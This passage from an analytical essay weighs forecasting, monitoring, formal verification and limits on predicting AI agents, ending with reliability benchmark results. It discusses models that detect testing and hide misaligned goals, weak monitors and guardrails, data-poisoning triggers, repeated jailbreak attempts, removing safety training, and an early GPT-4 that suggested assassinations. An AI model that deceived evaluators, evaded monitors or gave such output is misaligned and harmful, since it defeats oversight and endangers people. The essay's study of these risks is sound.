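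As an assessor, a fine-tuned language model matched the simple method with 18 ratings on familiar tasks but did worse on unfamiliar ones. These results are impressive for single answers, but the best of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, dates from 2024, and much of the current worry is about agents that work through long tasks.

How long a task takes a human expert already predicts a lot about whether an AI agent will complete it. The agent's chance of success falls along a smooth curve as tasks get longer. But this prediction is the same for every attempt at a task, and a supervisor watching an agent at work wants to know whether the current attempt is going wrong.

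*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can easily confuse predicting which tasks are hard with predicting which attempts will fail. In one example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each. It solves the first task nine times and the second once. A forecaster that uses no information about the agent's work, and only labels the first task easy and the second hard, scores an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 attempts. Within either task it scores exactly 0.50, because it gives every attempt the same chance of success.

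Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then analysed about 154,000 recorded attempts from three collections, plus others for which they had the models' internal states. More than 99.93% of the comparisons used to calculate the usual AUROC involved different tasks or different agents. When they compared attempts by the same agent at the same task, monitors that used the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55. The signal was stronger later in the run and for weaker agents, so it offers little early warning about strong agents.

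In the study's simulations, stopping runs early saved computation only once a monitor reached about 0.84 to 0.93. A team worried about catastrophe could tolerate many more false alarms than a team trying to save money, but with a monitor at 0.50 to 0.55 it would still be choosing which runs to stop almost at random. The study measured whether agents failed at their tasks, not whether they did damage, and a command that deletes a database may be easier to recognise than a bug fix that won't work. For now, forecasts are much more useful for deciding whether to give an agent a task than for deciding whether to interrupt it.

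A more capable forecaster doesn't necessarily fix this. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) studied a different kind of failure, in which a language model's training goes wrong. Excluding one rule that partly relied on the definition of failure itself, the best monitor caught 41% of the failures at the researchers' chosen rate of false alarms. Adding failure estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, two leading language models, to the numerical data barely improved the forecasts.

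### Systems that state their confidence and abstain

A system could also forecast its own failures and decline the tasks it expects to get wrong. How a developer scores answers in training matters a great deal here. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs nothing, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer costs *c* points and "I don't know" earns zero, a model that is right with probability *p* should answer only when

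*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining to answer. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If a wrong answer loses 99 points, the threshold rises to 99%. The developer has to choose the penalty for each use, since a wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong quiz answer. The rule depends on the model's confidence being accurate.

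The evidence on that is mixed. In the 2022 experiment, GPT-3's own confidence predicted its success slightly better than the assessor did. For the largest version, the Brier scores were 0.096 for GPT-3's confidence and 0.125 for the assessor. Language models were becoming better calibrated at that time, but Zhou and colleagues note that later fine-tuning, including training on people's preferences, significantly degraded this calibration.

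They see other drawbacks to having a model estimate its own performance. A model can draw only on its own training data, while an assessor can learn from the failures of many systems. The model usually has to run before it can produce an estimate. Its confidence typically concerns the next word or action, so it does little to predict whether a long task will succeed. And a developer who trains one model both to perform well and to judge its own performance may improve one while making the other worse.

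Reading the estimate from inside the model can avoid some of this. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), researchers trained simple probes on a model's internal activity from before it wrote anything, to predict whether it would answer mathematics and programming questions correctly. By using the probes to choose a model for each question, they matched the accuracy of a high-compute approach at 70% lower cost, though in some cases unreliable probes limited the results. A model's internal activity therefore contains usable information about whether it will answer a question correctly, but an agent would need much more than that to stop reliably before a damaging step in a long task.

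Zhou and colleagues also want systems to fail where people expect them to. They suggest penalising errors on easy tasks more heavily than errors on hard ones during training, and teaching models to abstain from tasks they can't do. Users could then reasonably assume that a model that handles hard problems will also handle easy ones. These remain proposals, and developers would need to monitor how often the model abstains, since it could avoid all errors by declining every task.

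### Formal guarantees

A probability of failure may not be reassuring if the failure would be catastrophic. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a stricter approach called Guaranteed Safe AI, which has three parts. A *world model* describes what the system's actions would do, a *specification* states which outcomes are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Ideally the verifier produces a proof that other people can check.

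For a coding agent working during a freeze, the specification might be that no live record changes. The world model would describe how each command affects the database, and the verifier would block any command it could not prove harmless. This seems achievable, because the rules of a database are known and exact, and engineers already use formal proofs on some critical software.

A proof about an AI system's behaviour applies to the real world only if the world model is accurate, which is harder to ensure in a hospital. A verifier could prove that a scheduling agent never double-books an operating theatre, but if the world model leaves out the clock change, two patients could still arrive for the same slot. Such a guarantee could still be a big improvement, since people can inspect and correct a written world model much more easily than a neural network, and can reuse it when they replace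 the AI system. For a system that gives medical advice or negotiates with people, the world model would have to cover biology or human behaviour, and nobody knows how to write one good enough to support a proof.

Zhou and colleagues contrast Guaranteed Safe AI with their own approach, which uses an assessor. Guaranteed Safe AI has to model what the system will output and what that output will do in the world, and they regard both as hard to predict. An assessor models neither and predicts the chance of success directly from the task. This makes it easier to build, but it gives only an estimate. Safety guarantees for general-purpose agents are still a research aim.

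### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his coauthors think the main danger comes from building systems that pursue goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they argue that current training methods can produce agents that deceive people or adopt goals no one gave them, such as self-preservation. They propose "Scientist AI", a system that would be "trustworthy and safe by design" because it is not an agent. It would develop theories about the world and use them to answer questions, with explicit estimates of uncertainty, but would not try to influence events.

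They suggest using Scientist AI to speed up research, including AI safety research, and as a guardrail on AI agents. An agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action causes serious harm, and ordinary software would block it if the chance was too high. This resembles the monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, though they had simpler systems in mind. A simple monitor may be unable to interpret a very capable agent's plans. Scientist AI is appealing because the monitor could be highly capable too, without anyone having to worry about its goals.

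Someone could make the system part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would make the most money and carrying out the answer. The system's safety would therefore still depend on who could use it and how. It is unclear, too, whether a system can become extremely good at understanding the world without acquiring anything like goals. The 2025 paper makes a case for a line of research but does not demonstrate a finished system.

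### Predictable but harmful

Predictability is not the same as safety. Zhou and colleagues describe a language model that sorts customers' complaints into five departments. If it always picks a wrong department, it is useless but perfectly predictable. They accept this and say developers should look for the best combination of validity and predictability. They mention a contest between AI agents in which Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable, so a user might reasonably prefer Juohmaru.

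The complaints example also shows how a predictability score can mislead. Zhou and colleagues define predictability as how often the best forecaster would correctly say whether the sorter is right, and they give a random sorter a score of 20%. This appears to be a slip, because a forecaster who always said "wrong" would be correct 80% of the time, even without being able to tell one complaint from another.

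The same effect is dangerous when failures are rare. Suppose one agent makes a £5 mistake in one task out of 10, and another destroys a £1 million database in one task out of 10,000. The first costs 50p per task on average and the second £100. If nobody can tell in advance which tasks will fail, the best forecast for each agent is its success rate, which gives a Brier score of 0.09 for the first and about 0.0001 for the second. By this measure the destructive agent is about 900 times more predictable, even though the forecast gives no warning of which task will destroy the database. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats the probability of failure, the rate of failures and their expected severity as separate things to assess.

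Zhou and colleagues can answer this because their definition lets validity include all the costs people care about. If the score is measured in pounds, the lost database dominates it. They also warn that forecasting rare events takes more than extrapolating from an average. But an assessor learns from past failures, and there are few examples of the worst ones. This is a serious weakness of the method, and restricting permissions or using formal guarantees can add the most here.

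Another difficulty is that the person who can predict the harm may not be the one who suffers it. For example, a debt collector's chatbot might dependably pressure people into paying money they don't owe. If the company measures validity by the money collected, the chatbot scores well and an assessor can forecast its results accurately. Better prediction gives the company no reason to stop, but it could help a court decide whether the company is liable. Zhou and colleagues point out that liability applies when someone could have avoided or reduced a foreseeable risk, and they want the test to be whether *any* diligent method could have predicted the harm. A company with access to a good forecast would struggle to claim that it could not have known.

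### Dependable for the wrong person

Making a system more dependable can also help someone who wants to do harm with it. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls one version of this the "bad principal problem". (Ó hÉigeartaigh is also a coauthor of the paper on predictable AI.) The principal is whoever the system is aligned with. Alignment here means the extent to which the system acts as its developer intended, which isn't quite the same as predictability, but much of the argument applies to both.

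If the principal has bad aims, alignment makes the system more useful for those aims and less risky for the principal to use. A totalitarian government might hesitate to rely on AI for mass surveillance if the system could fail badly or act against the government's interests, and alignment would remove that reason for restraint.

Guest and colleagues note, however, that the principal and the person attempting misuse are often different people. A company that runs a chatbot doesn't want it to help with bioweapons, so the more dependably the chatbot follows the company's intentions, the more dependably it refuses. The risk of misuse therefore depends on whose intentions the system follows. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible to users, and only then to avoid harm. The early version, which OpenAI never planned to release, served users more dependably, and this made it more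 dangerous to everyone else. A tester said that when he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them.

The distinction disappears when someone gets a copy of the model itself. In 2023, researchers could largely remove the safety training from a downloadable model for a few hundred dollars. Whoever does this becomes the new principal and keeps most of the dependability that the original developer built in. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend securing the most powerful models against theft, considering limits on who can download them, and offering access through a website or similar service instead. They also suggest licences for developers and controls on large computing clusters. Nearly all of these measures are ways of managing use. Guest and colleagues still expect work on alignment to be very beneficial overall if governments and companies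 take these precautions.

More reliable AI also helps people who misuse it, and how much this matters probably depends on what they lose when the system fails. A fraudster who sends 100,000 emails hardly cares if 5% are garbled, but a hospital may be unable to use a system with that error rate, so honest users gain more from reliability than he does. The balance is worse when a government is planning a coup or a surveillance state, because it has a lot to lose if the system fails. More reliable AI would help most with projects that currently require the loyalty and competence of many people.

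Even a well-meaning developer can do harm by making a system somewhat more dependable. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley". Suppose a company would gain £100 million from releasing a system and lose £1 billion, all it has, in a catastrophe. Release is worth the risk for the company if the chance of catastrophe is below about 10%. If the public would gain £1 billion but lose £100 billion, release is worth the risk for the public only if the chance is below about 1%. Safety work that reduces the chance from 15% to 5% would leave the public worse off, because the company would then release the system. A regulator could refuse a licence until the chance fell below 1%, but it would need a forecast it could trust, and the company would have a strong reason to give a low estimate.

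## Arguments that unpredictability cannot be removed

If nobody can predict what a very capable AI system will do, a regulator could wait forever for a forecast it can trust. People who expect such systems to remain unpredictable rely mainly on three arguments, based on the meaning of intelligence, the theory of computation and the limits of evidence. Each argument establishes something, but usually less than people claim when they cite it.

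### Predicting something smarter than you

The shortest argument comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*. By unpredictability he means that people cannot "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions a system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof goes like this:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any human.
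2. She could then make the same decisions herself.
3. That would make her as smart as the system.
4. But the system is smarter than any person by definition, so she cannot predict its decisions.

This is roughly right for a person working unaided. With a second copy of the system, she could run it on the same input and read off the decision without being clever, provided that the test run was safe and the copy faced the same conditions. Even without a copy, the proof shows only that she must guess wrong at least once. It would still hold if she foresaw 99 decisions out of 100, so it leaves open whether her forecasts are good enough to act on.

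Yampolskiy's own examples include Deep Blue and AlphaZero, programs that played board games better than any human. Their developers did not know which move would come next, but they could predict that the program would try to win, and it did. In chess, the standard Elo ratings put numbers on this. A player rated *D* points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half. That is about 0.91 with a gap of 400 points and 0.99 with a gap of 800. As a program improves, an amateur opponent gets worse at guessing its moves and better at guessing the result.

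Being unable to predict every action of an AI system doesn't rule out useful predictions, and Yampolskiy doesn't claim that it does. He accepts that people can make statistical forecasts that beat chance, and he quotes several writers who think people can do better than that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, expected that people could predict a good deal about a world run by superintelligence if they knew what values its creators would have.

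Chess is an unusually easy case, though. The programmers know the goal, the rules define every legal move, and no way of winning hurts anyone. An agent told to cut a hospital's costs could do so in many ways, and Yampolskiy points out that most paths to a desirable state of the world are unsafe or undesirable. Predicting that a capable agent will achieve its goal is also little comfort unless one knows the goal, and even then the prediction does not by itself prevent the outcome.

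It is often more useful to predict what a system *can't* do than what it will do. For example, we can be sure that Deep Blue won't move a pawn backwards, even if we can't predict its next move. Replit's separate databases support the same kind of prediction. But such a limit has to hold against strategies nobody has thought of. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both were ordinary humans. He also quotes a warning that human psychology is complicated and that past ways of exploiting it often came as a surprise. A physical limit, such as a missing network cable, is therefore probably safer than one that relies on a human supervisor to refuse the system's requests.

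Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be 100% safe, but that people can still make it safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design. Engineers in most industries would say the same about their own products.

### No checker works for every program

Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any yes-or-no question about what programs do, unless the answer is the same for all programs. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applied this kind of reasoning to whether an AI system would harm people. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applied it to alignment, and a longer version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence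 alignment*, was published in 2025.

Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already written a perfect judge function, *J*(*i*, *o*), which takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. It plays much the same role as the specification in Guaranteed Safe AI, such as "change no live record" during a freeze. They then ask whether a verifier, *V*, could read the code of any AI system and say whether all its outputs will satisfy *J*:

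1. Suppose *V* exists and is always right.
2. Someone writes a program, *M*, that runs *V* on *M*'s own code.
3. If *V* answers that *M* is always acceptable, *M* produces an unacceptable output.
4. If *V* answers that *M* is not always acceptable, *M* produces only acceptable outputs.
5. *V* is wrong about *M* in both cases, so no such *V* can exist.

The proof is sound, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that it restates established theorems. They stress that the result concerns *arbitrary* systems. No procedure can judge every program correctly, but people can still know much about a program they designed to be easy to check. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, a blog post that takes undecidability seriously as a threat to AI safety, notes that people build reliable calculators even though no general procedure can tell whether any given program will behave like one.

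According to the post, the theorem still shifts the burden of proof to developers. To guarantee safety, they would at least have to show that their system will never run arbitrary programs as part of its work, and it is unclear whether a system that limited could be generally intelligent. Putting the burden on developers seems fair, but this test is too strict, because a restriction around a system can hold no matter what the system computes. For example, a laptop without network hardware can run any program that fits in its memory, but it will never send an email.

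A verifier can also avoid the contradiction by sometimes answering "don't know". It could then certify only systems it can prove acceptable and reject the rest, including some good ones. Many compilers, which translate source code for a machine, already reject harmless code because they can't establish that it is safe. A hospital that needs only one safe scheduling agent could still use a verifier that would reject many others.

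Melo and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They want developers to start with components and operations that provably have a desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. They also propose that AI systems should always halt, because a judge function can't evaluate an output that never arrives.

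A basic neural network always halts because it does a fixed amount of calculation on an input of fixed size, so in principle someone could test it on every input. But an input of just 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values (roughly 1 followed by 301 zeros), which is far too many to test. Melo and colleagues suggest running the judge function on each output instead and returning a harmless default, such as a refusal, if the output fails. The guarantee then covers every output, and nobody has to predict what the outputs will be.

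Agents are harder because they call a model repeatedly, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. They also suggest training it on a reward with a time penalty,

*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*),

where *R* is the reward for reaching state *s* and the cost *C* keeps rising with time *t* until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is much the better idea. A time penalty stops an agent only if the agent really does maximise *U*, and whether a trained system pursues the goal its developers specified is exactly what the verifier was supposed to establish.

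Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting doesn't make an agent safe. An agent can delete a database and then stop on schedule. The filter depends entirely on the judge function. Someone could easily write one for "change no live record", but nobody knows how to write one for "do nothing harmful". A judge that looks at one output at a time would also approve each stage of the phishing attack that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

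Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that the proposal lets us check only one fixed system. He expects AGI, a system with broadly human-like general abilities, to rewrite itself. He uses Rice's theorem again to prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. So a lasting certificate is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving, and he no longer counts such a system as general. Asking a second AGI to check the first doesn't help, because someone would have to check the second.

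This matters for agents that keep learning after release, but the word "arbitrary" limits the claim here as it did before. A company can test each new version before using it, accept only rewrites that come with a proof of safety, or keep the agent's permissions somewhere the agent can't rewrite them. Gumbau Mezquita seems right to call such measures sacrifices, since each gives up some generality, speed or certainty. But companies are selling generality and speed, so they will be reluctant to give up much of either.

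### Endless rules fit the same evidence

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks testing cannot establish that a model is aligned, however much of it researchers do. He made the argument in a paper in the journal *AI & Society* and then for general readers in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, published in January 2025. It runs roughly as follows:

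1. People can put a language model in a practically infinite number of situations.
2. Researchers can observe it in only a tiny share of them, and never in the one that matters most, where it really has power over humanity.
3. Infinitely many rules fit whatever they observe, and many of those rules are misaligned.
4. Researchers therefore can't know which rule the model has learned until it misbehaves.

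Arvan compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a second rule, under which the model tells the truth until it gains power over people at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lies to achieve its goals. Both rules fit exactly the same evidence up to that moment. That date has passed, but any later one works as well. He thinks programming a model with good goals wouldn't help, because the model might have learned a misaligned interpretation of them.

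Philosophers will recognise the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Everything anyone has ever observed about gravity is consistent with gravity stopping next Tuesday. People still build bridges, because they consider some hypotheses far more likely than others before the evidence comes in. If *A* is the honest rule, *B* is the rule with the delayed betrayal, and both predict the test results *E* equally well, then by Bayes' theorem

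P(*B* | *E*) / P(*A* | *E*) = P(*B*) / P(*A*).

A researcher who thinks *B* a thousand times less likely than *A* before the tests will still think so afterward. Arvan is right that the tests give her no evidence for choosing between these two rules, but that doesn't mean she should be in complete doubt. She has to consider how likely the training was to produce each rule, and a rule with an arbitrary date in it seems a strange thing for training to produce.

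Arvan's strongest argument is that language models are harder to predict than gravity because they can recognise when researchers are testing them and give the answers they expect the researchers to want. He adds that safety training has failed to remove some of their deception. A misaligned model that reasons strategically would do best to hide its goals until it could act on them. Its rule would not have to specify a date on which its behaviour changes. "Pursue my goal, and don't get caught" is fairly simple, and a model that followed it would be deceptively aligned. The usual preference for simple hypotheses therefore gives less reason to rule out deceptive alignment than to rule out a law of gravity that changes on a set date.

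Even so, a model could betray people in this way only if it had a lasting goal of its own, could reliably tell tests from real use, and could conceal its plans from people who can read its reasoning and inspect its internals. Researchers can look for each of these. Arvan thinks the results would always come from too few situations. That would be a fair objection if researchers could only watch what a model does, but they can also examine its reasoning and internals.

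Engineers sometimes have better evidence than test results. A chip that divides one 64-bit number by another has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and checking a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years. After a faulty divider in its Pentium processor cost it $475 million in 1994, Intel turned to mathematical proofs about the circuits, which cover every pair, including those never tested. Nobody can produce such proofs for a large language model today, because its internal workings came from training and people understand only fragments of them. Arvan's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a clean test record, especially from a model that can detect when it is being tested, but he goes too far when he calls alignment impossible.

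### Living with systems nobody can fully predict

Societies already contain billions of people whose behaviour nobody can reliably predict. Arvan's remedy for AI, as given in Scientific American, is to use police, military and social practices that reward aligned behaviour, deter misaligned behaviour and "realign those who misbehave". This fits awkwardly with his premise that AI is unpredictable, because anyone relying on deterrence has to predict that the system would rather avoid the penalty. If finite evidence can't show that a model is honest, it can't show that the model is deterrable either. Arvan also expects a misaligned model to hide its misalignment until it can do serious harm, when policing may come too late.

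The machine-learning researcher Pedro Ortega develops the comparison with people much further in Adaptive Agents' *Beyond Alignment*. He calls AI a "pluripotent" technology, after the stem cells that can turn into almost any kind of cell. The same model can write code, compose music or help with a diagnosis, and nobody can list in advance everything it should and shouldn't do. He thinks the alignment agenda tries to build an angel. The founders of liberal democracies assumed that people were not angels, and relied on courts, elections and divided powers to limit the damage people could do and correct their mistakes.

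Ortega calls his alternative "robustness". Before a wide release, developers would stress-test their systems and try them out with regulators under controlled conditions. Afterwards, people would monitor the systems and could shut them down with a circuit breaker, much as stock exchanges pause trading in a crash. Regulators would focus on outcomes rather than a model's inner workings. The individuals who design, deploy and maintain a system would be responsible for what it does, as parents are for their children, and a company's limited liability would not protect them. Ortega answers the criticism that this approach is reactive by arguing that reacting is a fault only when people do it too slowly.

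This is more practical than Arvan's proposal and close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. It also needs less prediction, since a circuit breaker works whatever caused the losses. But institutions can manage unpredictable people partly because individuals can do only so much damage, work at human speed and can't copy themselves. An AI agent may have none of these limits. Ortega's examples also support more caution than his conclusion does. Drug companies have to run trials before they sell a drug, and he notes that the body has only a tiny, tightly controlled reserve of pluripotent stem cells and relies on specialised cells for most of its work. Applied to AI, that would mean using narrow systems for most jobs and general-purpose systems for few, which is roughly what Dobbe wants.

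Another proposal is to let AI agents keep one another in check. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues from undecidability that perfect alignment is unattainable. It therefore proposes maintaining a variety of agents with different aims, so that no single one dominates. In the paper's experiment, groups of language models held ten debates on ethical questions while a human or a contrarian model tried to shift their opinions. Freely downloadable models changed position more often and covered a wider range of ideas than proprietary ones, which the paper counts as resilience. This is weak evidence for safety, because the study measured opinions in conversation, not harm, and if a contrarian can easily persuade a model, a fraudster might do so just as easily. Different agents could also fail together or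 cooperate against people.

*Taming the Fire of Intelligence* raises the possibility of a more drastic response, never building AGI, because nobody currently knows whether it can be made safe. It compares AGI to fire, which people tamed by working out where they could use it safely, not by making as much of it as possible. One commenter replied that nobody has ever known anything in advance for certain, and that most alignment researchers gave up on guarantees some time ago. Another pointed out that "inherently unsafe" doesn't follow from "inherently unpredictable" without a definition of safety. The author answered that a system whose values nobody knows is dangerous, and that ignorance is a reason for caution.

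Yampolskiy doesn't call for this kind of restraint in his 2019 paper. The three arguments don't justify it on their own either, because almost no useful technology is completely predictable. The case for restraint depends on how bad the worst outcome could be and whether anyone could recover from it. Ortega's approach suits a coding agent that might delete a company's data, since the company can keep backups. But if a system permanently took control away from people, they would have no later chance to react.

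### When attackers can't predict the model either

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that unpredictability can also help safety by hindering people who want to break a model's safeguards. They treat a model's reply to a forbidden request as a guessing game in which the model builds the reply piece by piece and makes a mistake whenever it departs from the safe response it learned in training.

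Littlestone's dimension is the smallest number of mistakes that the best player can guarantee not to exceed. With eight possible responses it is at most three, because a good player can rule out at least half of the remaining responses with each mistake. Other researchers have proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient method can even approximate this number for large sets. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that neither a responsible user nor an attacker can predict how far the model will stray from its safe responses. They call this "safety symmetry" and think it favours the responsible user, who at least has a model that its developer has tested and repaired.

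The symmetry holds only if the attacker works through prompts, without retraining the model, and does not know the safe responses. Someone who tampers with the training data can plant a trigger and later use it quite predictably. Publishing the safe responses would also break the symmetry, which is a problem for proposals to let the public help decide how models should behave. Spelda and Stritecky suggest that developers collect people's preferences openly and then use them to write a separate, private set of responses.

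Their empirical evidence is a handful of requests about a harmless technical question. When they attached a paper containing the preferred answer, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both opened with the predicted sentence. This shows that someone who knows the preferred answer can sometimes steer a model towards it, but not that an attacker without that knowledge would struggle. The mathematical result has a similar gap, since a problem that is intractable in the worst case can be easy in most cases that come up.

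An attacker who can keep trying also has little need to predict which attempt will work. Suppose each attempt to get a forbidden answer has an independent 1% chance of success. After 300 attempts, his chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Spelda and Stritecky accept that attacks remain possible. The company running the model would probably do more good by noticing the first 50 failures and closing the account.

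## Do more capable models become more predictable?

If models become more predictable as they improve, companies will solve much of the problem by building better models, and separate work on predictability will matter less. Proofs about every possible program don't show whether this happens or how predictable today's models are. Accuracy scores don't either, because two equally accurate agents can fail in completely different ways.

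### Two agents that are both 90% accurate

Suppose agent A always fails the same 10 of 100 tasks, while agent B fails every task one time in ten, at random.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.9 |
| Errors after a majority vote of three runs | 10% | 2.8% |
| Errors after people take over ten tasks | 0% | 9% |

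Outcome consistency is again the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed.

Error-incoherence is the share of an agent's error that comes from scatter between runs. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the error of a run is its squared distance from 1. On each task, B's average result is 0.9 and its average error is 0.1. Of this, (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 is squared *bias*, where bias is the gap between B's average result and a perfect one. The other 0.09 is *variance*, the scatter of single runs around the average, so B's error-incoherence is 90%. A never varies between runs, so all of its error is bias. On pass/fail tasks like these, error-incoherence is also the chance that an agent that has just failed would succeed if it tried the same task again.

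A majority vote over three runs helps B because the vote is wrong only if at least two runs fail, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. It doesn't help A, which fails the same ten tasks every time. Assuming people make no mistakes, giving them those ten tasks eliminates A's failures, but somebody must first know which tasks they are. B has no particular set of bad tasks to hand over, so if people take any ten, it still fails a tenth of the remaining 90.

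A therefore suits an owner with good records of past failures, and B suits one who can run a task several times and compare the results before anything takes effect. This is easy for a refund decision, but an agent changing a database would have to make its attempts on copies, because comparing the results wouldn't restore data that one of the runs had deleted.

### Fifteen models, five runs per task

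Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks in which an agent browses the web, handles files and reasons through several steps to reach a short answer. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can change bookings and issue refunds. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

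Every model attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the team turned off the deliberate randomness in its word choice, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They also reworded each task in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 0.2. After finishing a task, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The language model GPT-4o then checked the record for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount.

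The Princeton team's main finding is that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. However, some of the twelve measures improved a great deal, according to the team's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Its least accurate agent solved 16.7% of tasks, averaged over the two benchmarks, and the agent ranked first for reliability solved 74.6%. Between these two agents, calibration rises from 0.36 to 0.93 and the share of tasks without a rule violation from 0.67 to 0.98, while outcome consistency rises only from 0.80 to 0.83.

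Agents mostly coped well with broken tools and rearranged data. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to a different search. Agents also tended to take similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the answer is right.

### Confident on average

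Agents have become better at estimating how often they succeed without becoming much better at telling which tasks they will fail. Suppose an agent solves 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor who has time to check only one task in five cannot use those reports to decide which ones to check.

Rabanser and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well agents separate their successes from their failures. Newer models generally scored higher on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest scored lower than older ones. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, which solved 80% of tasks, scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

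The overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, and it can rise simply because an agent gets more accurate. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an accuracy of 79.5% on τ-bench and a predictability score of 0.84. An agent that solved 79.5% of tasks and reported 79.5% confidence on every one would score 1 − 0.795 × 0.205, which is also 0.84. So on that benchmark, GPT-5.5's confidence ratings predicted its success about as well as its average accuracy would have. On GAIA they did slightly better, scoring 0.80 where using the average for every task would have scored 0.77.

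Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page shows that this older model had 42.3% accuracy on τ-bench and scored 0.53 for predictability. Giving the same confidence rating to every task could have scored 0.76. The model did worse because its confidence was usually far too high. Newer models mislead their users less, which is progress, but most models' confidence ratings still don't help a supervisor decide which tasks to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that, for most models on τ-bench, setting aside the tasks with the lowest confidence worked no better than setting aside tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

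The agents gave these ratings themselves after finishing the work. The ADeLe results suggest that a separate assessor might do better, but Rabanser and colleagues chose self-ratings because people who use leading models through ordinary interfaces can't inspect a model's internals and rarely have the data to train an assessor.

### Are real agents more like A or B?

Consistency is hard to interpret because an agent that fails nearly everything is also very consistent. On the dashboard, outcome consistency is between 0.81 and 0.87 for the four most accurate agents, between 0.55 and 0.73 for the ten in the middle, and 0.80 for the least accurate one. The strongest agents are therefore more consistent than the average ones, but comparing them only with the weakest doesn't show this.

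Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, the three top-ranked agents solve only 20% to 35% of the tasks, so some of their consistency probably comes from failing the same tasks every time. But the fourth-ranked agent solves 71.5% and is almost as consistent, so high accuracy doesn't rule out consistency.

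The dashboard's averages also allow a rough estimate of where real agents fall between A and B. Average variance is one minus the consistency score, divided by four. For the top-ranked agent, that is (1 − 0.83)/4, or about 0.04, compared with an average error of 0.25. After correcting for the small sample of five runs, variance between runs accounts for about a fifth of its error. If this agent fails a task, a second attempt would succeed about one time in five. For the least accurate agent, a second attempt would succeed less than one time in ten.

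By this estimate, even the best agents are closer to A than to B, which is good news for managing use. Most failures are on tasks that the agent would fail again, so a company that keeps good records can learn which tasks to give to people instead. Records help less with new tasks, and the agent's own confidence is a poor guide to whether it will fail them.

### How far to trust the reliability scores

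The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how the team combines the scores. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Robustness was already 0.92 for the least accurate agent and was 0.94 for the top-ranked one, so a third of the average had little room to rise. Between those two agents, the error rate falls by about 70%, while the shortfall from perfect reliability falls by about 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13. Reliability still lags, but by less than a chart of the raw scores suggests. The evidence that reliability has stopped improving is stronger for GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

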